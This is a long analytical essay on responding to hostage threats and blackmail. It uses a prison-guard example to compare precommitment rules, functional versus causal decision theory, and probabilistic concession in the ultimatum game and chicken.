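A successful rule can look like a failure. Suppose there are 100 captives and ten are undeterrable. Under the rule, ten officers die and the guard loses 1,000, whereas she would have lost 4,000 by always giving in. But the only threats anyone sees are the ten from undeterrable captives, because the rule deterred the other 90. Each time the guard refuses one of those ten, an officer dies, and she loses 60 more than if she had opened the gate.

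### How prisons write the rule

The US Code of Federal Regulations forbids negotiators in federal prisons to bargain over release, weapons, an exchange of hostages, or immunity from prosecution. This fixed list leaves little to the judgement of people under pressure, who might otherwise abandon a policy set in advance, a problem known as time inconsistency.

The other bans also make it easier to refuse release. A prisoner who could exchange hostages might swap an officer for someone whose life the prison would be less willing to risk, which is the weakness Lapan and Sandler identified. If he expected to negotiate immunity from punishment even if his threat failed, he would have nothing to lose by trying, and even a small chance of release would tempt him.

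The regulation also separates the people who talk to the prisoner from those who decide. The warden does not ordinarily negotiate directly. Trained negotiators carry messages between the prisoner and a command centre, and have no authority to decide anything themselves. Federal Bureau of Prisons guidance, printed alongside the regulation, describes a typical team as a leader, two negotiators, a mental health expert and a record-keeper.

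A negotiator who has spent hours talking to a man with a knife may badly want to give him something. Under this arrangement, he can truthfully say he has no power to do so. But the command centre still has that power, much as the house buyer's bet only moved the bargaining to a third person, so the ban on bargaining over release has to bind the command centre too. The regulation names no official who may waive the ban, but it also sets no penalty for breaking it, so its force depends largely on what breaking it would do to a person's career.

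Captive staff have no authority, and everyone else must disregard their orders. The Bureau's guidance applies this to staff of every rank, on the grounds that they are under duress. If the prisoner seized the warden, staff would have to disregard her order to open the gate.

The rule voids a captive officer's orders because his interests conflict with the prison's. He might count his own death as a loss of 1,000 and his share of the harm from the escape as only 1. He would then want the gate opened if release lowered his chance of death by more than a tenth of a percentage point, while the prison would require a reduction of more than 40 points. A fine or dismissal would probably not stop him from giving the order. If his orders counted, he could therefore give in to a threat far too weak to justify release for the prison. Because they don't count, a prisoner gains nothing by seizing senior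 staff for the orders they could give. Schelling thought that rotating watchmen, or pairing them at random, protected them from threats in a similar way.

Local rules can be less strict. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Hostages* bars inmates from winning release by taking hostages. The wording is firmest when the hostage works for the Department, in which case staff may not consider letting the inmate escape "under any circumstances". But the next sentence allows exceptions if the Sheriff, the Undersheriff or an appointed Assistant Sheriff personally approves them.

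The exception keeps the decision away from the people at the scene and lets the Department release a prisoner if refusing would be catastrophic. But a prisoner who knows about the exception also knows that he has to persuade the Sheriff. Schelling warned that any loophole the other side can see weakens a commitment, and this one is in writing. A prisoner who thinks the Sheriff would make an exception for a large enough group of hostages has a reason to take more of them. The damage may be small if exceptions are rare enough, since the prisoner in the running example needs more than a one in three chance of release to make a threat worthwhile.

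### Whether the rule sacrifices hostages

Critics object that such a rule sacrifices some hostages to protect other people. HSToday's *A 50 Year Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* describes how captors killed two Americans and a Belgian shortly after broadcasters carried a US president's public refusal. Defenders of the rule reply that fewer people will take hostages if it gets them nothing.

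Finkelstein proposes judging between them by asking whether people would choose a ban on negotiating if they had to decide before knowing whether they would be taken hostage. Finkelstein grants that the case for a ban has always seemed formidable, but argues that it does not fully account for the hostage's perspective.

The prison example suggests that this perspective can change the answer, even if nobody yet knows which officer a prisoner will seize. Suppose an officer counts being held and then freed as a loss of 50, and being killed as a loss of 1,000. If the prison always gives in, officers lose about 50 per captive. If it never gives in, they lose 1,000e per captive, where e is the share of captives who cannot be deterred. The rule therefore benefits officers only if that share is below about 5%, but it benefits the prison up to 40%. Between those figures, the rule benefits the prison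 and the public but harms the officers.

A rule against release can save officers' lives only if some officers would die even when the prison gives in, perhaps in the struggle when a captive seizes them. If none would, and captives always keep their word, a prison that always gives in loses no officers, so the rule can only add deaths. If one seizure in ten would kill the officer even when the prison gives in, the rule saves officers' lives as long as fewer than one captive in ten would seize an officer despite the rule.

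People who object to the rule must assume that many captives would make threats anyway. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that most terrorist groups take hostages mainly for intimidation and propaganda, and usually ask for money only as a fallback. That doesn't show that the guard should give in, because if captives care only about publicity, a concession may not save the hostage. The objection requires captives who want publicity enough to act even when they expect a refusal, and who also want the concession enough to spare the hostage in return. The prisoner who gets 3 from a refused siege and 18 from a successful one fits this description, so the combination is possible, but a guard would need some evidence that it is common.

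Some arguments for refusing do not depend on deterrence. Researchers at the think tank RAND found little evidence that refusal deters kidnappers, but they still saw good reasons to refuse. Releasing prisoners would undermine the criminal justice system, ransoms would pay for more terrorism, and political concessions would give hostage-takers a say in foreign policy. In the prison example, such effects add to the harm of a release. If refusal deterred nobody, they would justify refusing only if they raised that harm from 40 to more than 100, and a guard who put it that high would refuse without needing a rule.

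## The case for refusing without a prior commitment

A guard may face a threat with no rule to follow, perhaps because the warden is new or nobody thought to write one. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that the guard should refuse anyway, because refusing is part of the best policy for what to do in each situation she might face. On this view, she needs no penalty or time lock to hold her to that policy, as long as she reasons well and captives can tell how she reasons.

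### Rational dispositions

David Gauthier made an early version of this argument about nuclear deterrence. A country may want no nuclear strikes or, failing that, as few as possible. Once an enemy has attacked, striking back only makes things worse. But an enemy who expects retaliation may never attack. In a 1984 article, Gauthier argued that if deterrence makes it rational to intend to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. Dworkin (1985) explains in *Nuclear Intentions* that Gauthier thought carrying out a rational threat needed no separate justification.

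The warden can reason in the same way. If only one prisoner in ten would threaten a warden disposed to refuse, she loses 10 per prisoner on average with that disposition, compared with 40 if she were disposed to release. The disposition to refuse is therefore the rational one to have, and on Gauthier's 1984 view it is also rational to act on it when a prisoner does threaten her, even though the officer dies.

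Gauthier reasoned the same way about promises. Darwall's *Rational Agent* describes the theory of "constrained maximization", under which people should keep mutually beneficial agreements even when they could gain by breaking them, and otherwise do whatever is best for themselves. People who accept it can make agreements that others can't. Gauthier concluded from this that the theory is correct, not merely useful to believe.

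The philosopher David Lewis rejected this inference in *Devil's Bargains*. He held that whether it is rational to form an intention is a separate question from whether it is rational to carry it out. He granted that retaliation can be rational if it serves some purpose at the time, as when a country has staked its reputation on it. A warden has such a purpose if she refuses an early prisoner to deter later ones, but not if nobody will ever threaten her again.

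Derek Parfit tested the idea by imagining people who can read one another's dispositions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), threat-fulfillers always carry out their threats and could enslave everyone else by threatening to destroy both sides. The best defence is to become a threat-ignorer, who ignores every threat, even when doing so will make things worse for her. Parfit (2001) returned to the case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. In this version, you are on a desert island with a threat-fulfiller who has a bomb, and you manage to become a threat-ignorer. If he threatens you anyway, ignoring him will kill you both. Parfit thought it could be rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it.

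Gauthier later gave up part of the 1984 view. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he still held that it can be rational to keep an assurance even when doing so is somewhat to your disadvantage, but no longer that it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed. Roughly, the new test is whether carrying out an intention leaves you better off than if you had never formed it. The warden's refusal fails this test once the prisoner has made his threat, because she loses 100 by refusing and would have lost only 40 if she had been disposed to release him.

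Steven Brams and a co-author also objected that Gauthier's original calculation makes sense only if some precommitment guarantees the retaliation. Without one, it is unclear why the disposition that was best before the attack should still count afterwards, when a peaceful disposition is best. Anyone who argues that the warden should refuse without a commitment has to explain why the disposition that was best before the threat still matters after it.

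### Blackmailers who predict the answer

One explanation is that the threat resulted from a prediction of the choice she is now making. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a case called counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has grown rich by trading shares. A researcher gets hold of its source code, from which he can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, the system can stop it only by sending him $100 million within a day. He hates risk, so he will release it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

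If the system follows causal decision theory, it pays. The virus is already out, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. If the system were going to refuse, he would foresee that too and not release the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein recommend choosing a whole policy instead of a single act. A policy pairs each thing the system might observe with a response, and the system picks the policy with the best average result. It then gives the response that the policy pairs with what it actually observes. "Refuse if the virus appears" is a better policy than "pay if the virus appears", because the researcher never releases the virus against a system that would refuse. So if the virus does appear, the system refuses.

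A causal reasoner would have committed itself to refusing if it had the chance before the researcher got the code. But Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant, retro blackmail, in which it has a chance to commit and doesn't. The researcher studies an old copy of the code, and the system can rewrite itself after he obtains the copy but before he decides. The system reasons that nothing it does now can affect the copy, so if the blackmail is coming anyway, it would rather be free to pay. It might even spend up to $49 million to avoid becoming a system that refuses. The researcher can predict this reasoning from the old code, so he releases the virus.

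A human guard could be in a similar position. Suppose a prisoner knew the guard well years ago, has heard nothing of her since, and is deciding from memory whether to threaten her. A rule she adopts today cannot influence him. But if he understood how she thinks, he may correctly predict what she will decide.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar case, mechanical blackmail, to show how functional decision theory handles a threat that has already arrived. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. The program then sends the victim a letter.

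A causal reasoner who opens the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. A functional reasoner refuses, even though she is holding the letter, because she considers what would follow from each answer her decision procedure might give on seeing such a letter. If the answer is to pay, the blackmailer will have foreseen it and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If the answer is to refuse, the blackmailer will have foreseen that too, and she will almost certainly not have received a letter.

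Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she does use the letter, even though she seems to ignore it, because it determines which question she asks, namely how to respond to a letter like this one. But she doesn't assume that the letter would have come whatever her answer was.

She may also refuse if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses, even if she knows that this letter is one of the mistakes. If the chance of a mistake is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second figure as 0.011%, but that would make refusing cost only $110.)

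### A letter that only brings bad news

The blackmailer's program causes the harm her letter describes, but in XOR blackmail, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, the letter's writer has no influence over the harm. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse.

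This letter works against a homeowner who follows evidential decision theory, the theory that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Once she has the letter, paying would be good news because it would mean that she has no termites, so she pays. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and the predictor can collect $1,000 from her whenever the house has none.

Causal and functional reasoners both refuse, but for different reasons. The causal reasoner sees that nothing she does now can change whether the house has termites. The functional reasoner thinks a different answer would have changed whether she got the letter, but not whether the house had termites.

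An earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein shows how expensive the evidential mistake can be. An investor faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. An investor who would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and so loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one who would refuse.

Suppose an honest prisoner sends the warden a note saying that either no riot is coming and she will release him, or a riot is coming and she won't. If he has no part in any riot, this is not a threat, and she can refuse on causal grounds alone. But the prisoner in the workshop is holding the knife, and what he does with it depends on her answer, so she needs the functional argument to justify refusing him in a one-off case.

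### What the captive must be able to predict

The functional argument works only if the captive's decision to threaten depends on a good enough prediction of the guard's response. Let p be the chance that he threatens her if her reasoning leads her to release him, and q the chance that he threatens her if it leads her to refuse. On average she loses 40p by releasing him and 100q by refusing, so she should refuse only if q is less than 40% of p.

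The cut-off depends on what is at stake. The table assumes that the person making the threat always targets someone who would give in.

| Case | Loss from giving in | Loss from the threatened harm | Refusing is better if a refuser faces the threat less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 67% of the time |
| The warden | 40 | 100 | 40% of the time |
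| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% of the time |

The warden's cut-off equals the break-even share for a rule against release, because a functional reasoner acts as she would have committed herself to act. But a rule works by changing what captives expect, while the functional reasoner has done nothing to change their expectations and relies on them already understanding her.

An accurate prediction is not always enough to justify refusing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to choose one way in Newcomb's problem and English people the other. Such a predictor doesn't work through anyone's reasoning. Similarly, a prisoner might expect release only because the last three wardens gave in. He may usually be right, but he would have made the same prediction if this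 warden's reasoning had led her to refuse. Then q equals p, and functional decision theory agrees with causal decision theory that she should release him.

Abram Demski, a defender of the theory, replied that even crude forecasts may be partly connected to a person's reasoning. Whatever led the earlier wardens to give in may also influence this one. But a weak connection may not be enough. If some prisoners work out her reasoning correctly and the rest would threaten her regardless, she should refuse only if more than 60% of them have worked it out. (A captive can also resolve to threaten her whatever she would do, which raises the question of whose resolution comes first.)

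Human guards will rarely meet captives who can predict them that well. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli expect AI systems to face good predictors much more often, because others can copy or inspect the systems' code.

### Whether the person who pays does better

Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse a blackmailer who demands $1, but the two theories disagree about this case only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily reliable. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional reasoner would refuse only if the blackmailer mistakenly targeted refusers less than once in a million times. But Schwarz can stipulate a blackmailer that reliable, in which case the functional reasoner would accept ruin to save a dollar.

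One commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the supposed bad result is impossible, because a refuser would never receive the letter if the blackmailer were infallible. But Schwarz's blackmailer is fallible. Another defender of refusing suggested that the person holding the letter may be hypothetical, existing only in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

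A deeper disagreement is about how to measure success. Defenders of functional decision theory count everyone who follows it, including the people blackmailers leave alone. Schwarz concedes that selfish people who follow the theory often do better by this measure. He would rather compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it. Among those who already have the letter, the ones who pay do better.

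He also thinks we can explain the appeal of refusing without a new decision theory. A proud person might rather be ruined than submit to a blackmailer. If the warden counted the humiliation of giving in as a loss of more than 60, she would be tough in Kreps and Wilson's sense, and refusing would be the right choice under causal decision theory. Her aversion to humiliation would protect her as well as functional reasoning would, but only if she really felt it, so a warden who cares only about the officer and the public can't rely on it.

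Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the result depends only on what people do in the problem, not on how they decide. They admit they cannot define fairness precisely. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge to show how much depends on the definition. A demon offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1,000,000 only if the demon thinks you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Functional reasoners would take one box in the original, so they get $1,000 in this one, while causal reasoners get $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this problem is no less fair than the original.

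A commenter replied that people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy, but almost nobody behaves like this demon. That seems right about ordinary life, and it helps the warden, since most captives who study her will want to know whether she would give in. But the case for refusing then depends on what kinds of captives there are. The argument over fairness continued in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, imagined a government that tortures anyone who believes functional decision theory. A reply on LessWrong pointed out that one could invent such a government for any theory.

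### Whether the theory recommends acts known to be worse

MacAskill's main objection to functional decision theory is that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and tests the theory against it with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. She would have put no bomb there if she had expected you to take the left one. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't influence anyone else.

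Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. If that were your choice, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb there, and you would have saved $100. MacAskill finds this far less plausible than anything causal or evidential decision theory recommends. A milder version of the same objection applies to the warden's case. If she is certain that the prisoner will keep his word either way, she knows that refusing will mean a loss of 100 and releasing him a loss of 40, yet the theory may still recommend refusing.

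Demski replied that Bomb describes a bet that has gone wrong. Before the prediction, planning to go left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, and planning to go right costs $100 for certain. Going left is the better plan unless your life is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to you. Demski thinks complaining about the plan after seeing the bomb is like calling a good bet irrational because it lost. Causal decision theory requires that a plan still be best at each later point, as backward induction also assumes. Demski's version of the theory requires only that the plan be best at the start.

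But unlike a gambler who has lost and can't take back the bet, the person looking at the bomb can still walk away. MacAskill doubts that anyone should keep judging by earlier odds. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since found you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski agrees, because the best plan all along was to eat whichever you turned out to like. They disagree only when what you observe depends on a prediction of how you will respond to it.

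The theory's answer in Bomb also depends on how the predictor made her forecast. Another commenter noted that if she ran a simulation of you in which the left box looked empty, then seeing a bomb proves that she made a mistake. The best plan would be to go left if you see no bomb and right if you see one. The theory implies that you should burn, which is the answer MacAskill objects to, only if the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb.

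MacAskill suggests judging dispositions and acts separately, each by its effects. On his view, the warden may do best to be the sort of person who refuses, but if a prisoner threatens her anyway and that disposition leads her to refuse, her refusal is still irrational. This is close to Parfit's view. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call an act rational if it follows from the way of deciding that does best. They add that a causal reasoner who expects to meet predictors would want to stop reasoning causally, which they think is a strange thing for a correct theory to recommend.

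Both sides can therefore agree on what kind of warden a prison should hire, but they disagree about what she should do if she faces a prisoner with a knife and can still choose. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, describes the wider debate as an impasse between people with firm intuitions and proposes treating LessWrong-style decision theories as theories of commitment.

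### Whether the theory has an adequate formal statement

Functional decision theory asks what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different answer than it does. If the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, this is like asking what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5. Schwarz, who refereed an early version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objected that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false assumption. The warden could then prove both that the prisoner would have kept quiet and that he wouldn't have. A later presentation of the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but it too relies on a special kind of dependence between a decision procedure and copies or predictions of it.

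MacDermott and colleagues offer a more precise definition. They draw a graph of what influences what, with the agent's decision rule as a separate item from the act it produces. Writing U for how good the result is, E for its average, and "do" for setting something directly and letting the effects follow, the two theories maximise different quantities:

- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(act), observations]
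- Functional decision theory: E[U | do(decision rule)]

In the prison case, the causal formula holds the threat fixed and gives -40 for release and -100 for refusal. In the functional formula, the prisoner's forecast of what the warden will do changes with the warden's rule. If all prisoners would threaten a warden who releases, but only one in ten would threaten a warden who refuses, the formula gives -40 for release and -10 (a tenth of -100) for refusal.

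MacDermott and colleagues show that in some problems the functional theory differs from the causal one only because it leaves out the observations, so a causal theory that also left them out would give the same answers. If a prisoner has watched the warden for years, the habits of thought that now guide her have also shaped his forecast of her choice through ordinary causes. She can therefore evaluate a policy of refusing without supposing anything impossible. She needs logical dependence, which is more doubtful, only if no such causal link connects her present reasoning to his forecast, as in retro blackmail or when two people happen to think alike.

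But someone still has to draw the graph, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes are running the same procedure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign only where ours doesn't. Whether it is doing the same sums depends on what the minus sign means in that country. Demski correctly answers that causal decision theory also takes a graph as given. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there are good accounts of how to discover causes by observation and experiment, and that nobody has an equivalent method for the dependence their theory needs. A warden who wants to apply it must guess how far the prisoner's forecast depends on her own reasoning, and with her numbers, that guess can determine whether she opens the gate.

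## The case for giving in with a limited probability

Some captives will threaten to kill an officer even if the warden always refuses to release them, and when she refuses, the officer dies. She could save some of those officers by occasionally releasing a captive, provided she does it too rarely for a threat to be worth making. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested it for bargaining over money and later used it in *planecrash*, an online novel in which children learn how to respond when offered an unfair share of sweets. Admirers of the idea have since applied it to threats.

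### The ultimatum game

The children's lesson is a version of the ultimatum game, which economists have often run as an experiment. Two people play once to divide $10. The proposer names a split. If the responder accepts, each gets the share named, and if she rejects it, both get nothing. A causal reasoner would accept $1 because rejecting it would leave her with nothing, so a proposer who knows how she reasons will offer her $1.

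She would do better if the proposer could foresee that she would reject anything below $5. However, Yudkowsky points out in *Ultimatum Game* (2016) that two people who both insisted on a fair share would get nothing if one thought $5 was fair and the other $4.99. He suggests that she accept low offers some of the time. An offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6, so if she accepts it with probability p, he averages $6p, which is less than the fair $5 as long as p is below 5/6. She might therefore accept 83% of the time. He would then average $4.98, slightly less than if he had offered $5, and she would average $3.32.

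For any offer below $5, the limit is 5 divided by what the proposer would keep. The table compares these limits, rounded down, with acceptance rates from one set of experiments that *Ultimatum Game* reports.

| Offer | Limit on the chance of accepting | How often people accepted | Proposer's average against those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
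| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

People reject low offers far more often than this account requires, possibly because proposers can't tell whom they are facing. Suppose most responders accept $3 70% of the time, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few soft ones accept it 90% of the time, which gives him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, offering $3 pays better than offering $5, and the others have to reject it more often to compensate.

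The method wastes money whenever the responder rejects an offer. Yudkowsky proposed it after Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining method can always avoid waste and also give people no reason to lie about what they want. Nobody has derived the method from a formal decision theory, and Yudkowsky presents it as an informal suggestion.

Yudkowsky had taken a first step in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In its example, two players can get 12 each by always cooperating, or 8 each by never cooperating. If one player demands a deal that gives him 14 and the other 9, she should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8. But she can accept 11 for him and 10 for herself, because he gets less than the fair 12 and so gains nothing by claiming that fairness favours him. Yudkowsky noted at the time that this principle rules out giving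 in to blackmail. But it can allow giving in with a limited probability, because a blackmailer who gets his way only some of the time can end up worse off on average than if he had made no threat.

### A threat in the game of chicken

The game of chicken shows how often one can give in without losing too much. Two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains nor loses. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which seems fair and would give each of them 2 on average.

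Suppose instead that one driver locks his steering wheel in full view of the other. If she were sure to swerve, she would lose only 1, but he would get 5, and every driver who expected this of her would lock his wheel. If she were sure not to swerve, any driver who locked his wheel anyway would cost her 100. If she swerves with a probability of 97%, he averages

0.97 × 5 - 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

which is less than the 2 he would have got from the coin. She loses about 4 on average. At 98% he would average 2.9, and locking the wheel would pay.

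### The guard's odds

In the prison, the captive gets 0 if he makes no threat, so the guard has to keep his average from threatening below 0. He gains 10 if she releases him and loses 5 if she refuses and he carries out the harm. If she releases him with probability p, he expects

10p - 5(1 - p) = 15p - 5,

which is negative as long as p is below one third. At 30%, he loses 0.5 on average by threatening her.

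The guard loses an average of 82 per threat if she releases the captive 30% of the time, and about 80 just below the limit, compared with 100 if she always refuses. A captive who wants only his freedom and knows the odds still won't make a threat, so she loses nearly 20 less on each threat from an undeterrable captive, provided that he spares the officer in return for release. If one captive in ten is undeterrable, she loses an average of 8.2 per captive at 30%, compared with 10 if she never gives in and 40 if she always does. Always giving in is better than giving in with a limited probability only when at least about half of captives are undeterrable, whereas it is better than never giving in once the share passes 40%.

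The driver can swerve 97% of the time, but the guard can open the gate less than a third of the time, because a crash would be far worse for the other driver than carrying out the stabbing would be for the captive. If the captive gains G from freedom and loses L by carrying out the harm, the guard can give in with a probability of at most L/(G + L).

| Captive's loss from carrying out the harm | Limit on the chance of release | Guard's average loss per threat at the limit |
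|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 5 | 33% | 80 |
| 10 | 50% | 70 |
| 40 | 80% | 52 |
| 90 | 90% | 46 |

If the guard always gives in, the captive never has to carry out his threat, so what he would lose by doing so doesn't affect his decision to make it. That loss matters a great deal once the guard sometimes refuses. A prison that punishes the killing of hostages more severely can therefore release captives more often without encouraging more threats.

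The first row is a problem because a captive who loses nothing by carrying out the harm expects 10p from a threat. This is positive for any p above zero, so even one release in a thousand would give him a reason to try. A prisoner serving life without parole may be close to this position. Some captives may even gain from the harm. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes, carrying out a threat can earn a person respect and make later threats more credible, although the damage to their reputation probably outweighs this in most cases.

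Bluffers cause a similar problem. The formula assumes that a captive whom the guard refuses will carry out the harm and suffer the consequences. If he can instead drop the threat and return to his cell unpunished, he loses nothing when refused, so his expected gain is also 10p. The prison must therefore either punish the threat itself or be able to tell a binding threat from a bluff, neither of which is necessary if the guard always refuses.

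### What the guard must know about the captive

The limit depends on G and L, which the guard can only estimate. Suppose she releases captives 30% of the time because she thinks freedom is worth 10 to them. If freedom is worth 45 to one captive, perhaps because he has a safe country to flee to, the limit for him is 10%. At 30% he expects to gain 10, so he makes the threat.

The guard loses more on each threat by setting the chance of release too high than by setting it too low. If she sets it at 9% when 30% would have been safe, she loses an extra 12.6 on each threat that would have come anyway. If she sets it at 30% when the limit is 10%, she loses 82 to a captive who would otherwise have left her alone. Unless threats from captives who can't be deterred are common, she should stay well below her best estimate of the limit.

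Supporters of the method accept this. They advise someone who knows nothing about what the other side stands to gain or lose to refuse, as a strict rule would require. They advise someone who knows a little to choose a probability of giving in that is low enough to be safe. A prison often knows something, such as how long a man still has to serve.

The guard also has to allow for how other guards behave, for the same reason that responders have to allow for soft responders. If captives can't tell guards apart and one guard in ten always opens the gate, the others must keep their own chance of release below about 26% to hold the overall chance below a third. If a third of guards always open it, the others can't deter anyone even by always refusing.

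### Making the odds believable

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a small real-life trial. An employee at a financial technology company wanted an honest performance rating, so he told his boss in advance how likely he was to stay: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a rating below average, and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. This proves little, since nobody knows what rating he would have got if he hadn't announced these odds. He also ran a risk analytics team, where colleagues are used to probabilities. One reader warned that in most workplaces he would have lost people's trust for good.

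His boss didn't see him roll the die, but he had offered to prove the roll was honest with a standard method from cryptography. The person using it picks a secret number that will determine the result and publishes a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can use to work out the number. Afterwards they reveal the number, and anyone can scramble it again to check that it matches. A guard could use the same method to show that she hadn't invented the result after hearing who the hostage was.

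A harder problem is getting the guard to obey the draw, because a plan to randomise is as open to time inconsistency as a plan to refuse every time. If she sets the probability of release at 30%, she has to refuse seven times in ten, but a causal reasoner facing a one-off threat would open the gate in those cases too. A captive who foresees this will expect her to open it every time. Randomising therefore doesn't replace a commitment, or the kind of reasoning that leads a guard to refuse without one.

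Another reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that even honest odds can let people persuade themselves that they will be lucky, where a flat refusal would not. Slight optimism is enough to make a threat seem worthwhile. If the prisoner hears 30% but feels his own chances are closer to 40%, he expects to gain 1 from a threat instead of losing 0.5. The guard can allow for this too by lowering the odds further, but each reduction takes away some of what she hoped to gain by randomising.

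### Captives who ask again

A captive can raise his chance of release by repeating his demand after a refusal. Suppose the prisoner demands release at noon, the guard's draw goes against him, and he sets a new deadline of one o'clock instead of stabbing the officer. If the guard makes a new draw for each demand, with a 30% chance of release each time, he has a 66% chance of release within three demands, and his expected gain is almost 5. Within ten demands, his chance of release is 97%.

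The ultimatum game has the same weakness if the proposer may try again. He can start by offering $1, which the responder accepts half the time, and offer $5 if she rejects it. He then averages $7 and she averages $3, although she never accepts either offer more often than the limit allows. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives a related warning that a buyer who refuses to pay a fair price isn't worse off for getting a smaller deal if he can get the same deal again next door.

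The guard can protect herself by drawing once for each captive and refusing every later demand for release. She could also spread the risk over several demands. If she expects three, she can keep the total chance of release below a third by giving in to each with a probability of no more than 12%. But she has to guess the number correctly, and a captive who knows her guess will make one more demand than she planned for.

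In ordinary bargaining, a seller who has sworn to ignore second offers can lose a good sale, because a buyer who made a low offer may come back with a better one after his other plans fall through. Supporters of the method suggest turning down all the early offers, explaining the policy, and letting chance decide only on the last one. That helps if the seller can tell which offer is the last, but it is hard to write a rule that allows a new offer from a buyer whose situation has changed and excludes one from a buyer who is only testing the seller. The guard has less to lose from being strict, since she can refuse to reconsider release and still discuss food, a doctor or the terms of surrender.

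### When a release is permanent

The calculations so far use averages, which suit a prison service that faces many threats and can accept a few escapes. If guards give in with 30% probability, ten undeterrable captives would win three releases on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. That may be tolerable if the police usually catch escaped prisoners within days.

If nobody could ever recapture the captive, freedom would be worth more to him, which lowers the limit, and his release would do more harm, which leaves the guard less to gain from it. Suppose that freedom is worth 95 to him and that the harm to her from his release is 90 instead of 40. The limit falls to 5%. Since the harm from the carried-out threat is 100, an occasional release reduces her expected harm by at most 5% of the difference between 100 and 90, or 0.5 per threat. That reduction is so small that she would do better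 to keep a plain rule against release, which is easier to explain and check. If release would do more harm than the carried-out threat, as many people would think of a dangerous AI system that nobody could shut down again, she has no reason to randomise.

### Drawing lots over a life

A warden who let an officer be killed because of a die roll would have to explain that decision to the officer's family. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, studied how people react to leaving such choices to chance. They told Dutch students about an old woman and a young man who both needed the only free intensive care bed after an accident. The young man had caused the accident but had longer to live. Of the 61 students who judged the arguments, 36 thought the two sides were equally strong. Of the 58 who were asked what the doctors should do, only 10 chose to toss a coin. When the researchers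 asked a new group which choice would be fairest, support for the coin rose, but only to 16 out of 45.

Officials have been disciplined for leaving much less serious decisions to chance. Keren and Teigen mention a Michigan judge whom the state's supreme court reprimanded for flipping a coin to decide where two girls would spend Christmas, and a New York judge who was censured for flipping one to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. The second judge's critics objected that he had not reasoned his way to the sentence, though they had no complaint about the sentence itself.

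The warden's position is worse than that of the doctors, who could say that they had no better reason to save one patient than the other. Once the prisoner has made his threat, she has a good reason to release him, but the draw may require her to refuse, in order to deter people who will never know that she deterred them. The novel's teachers caution the children that carrying out such threats in real life is far more complicated than dividing sweets.

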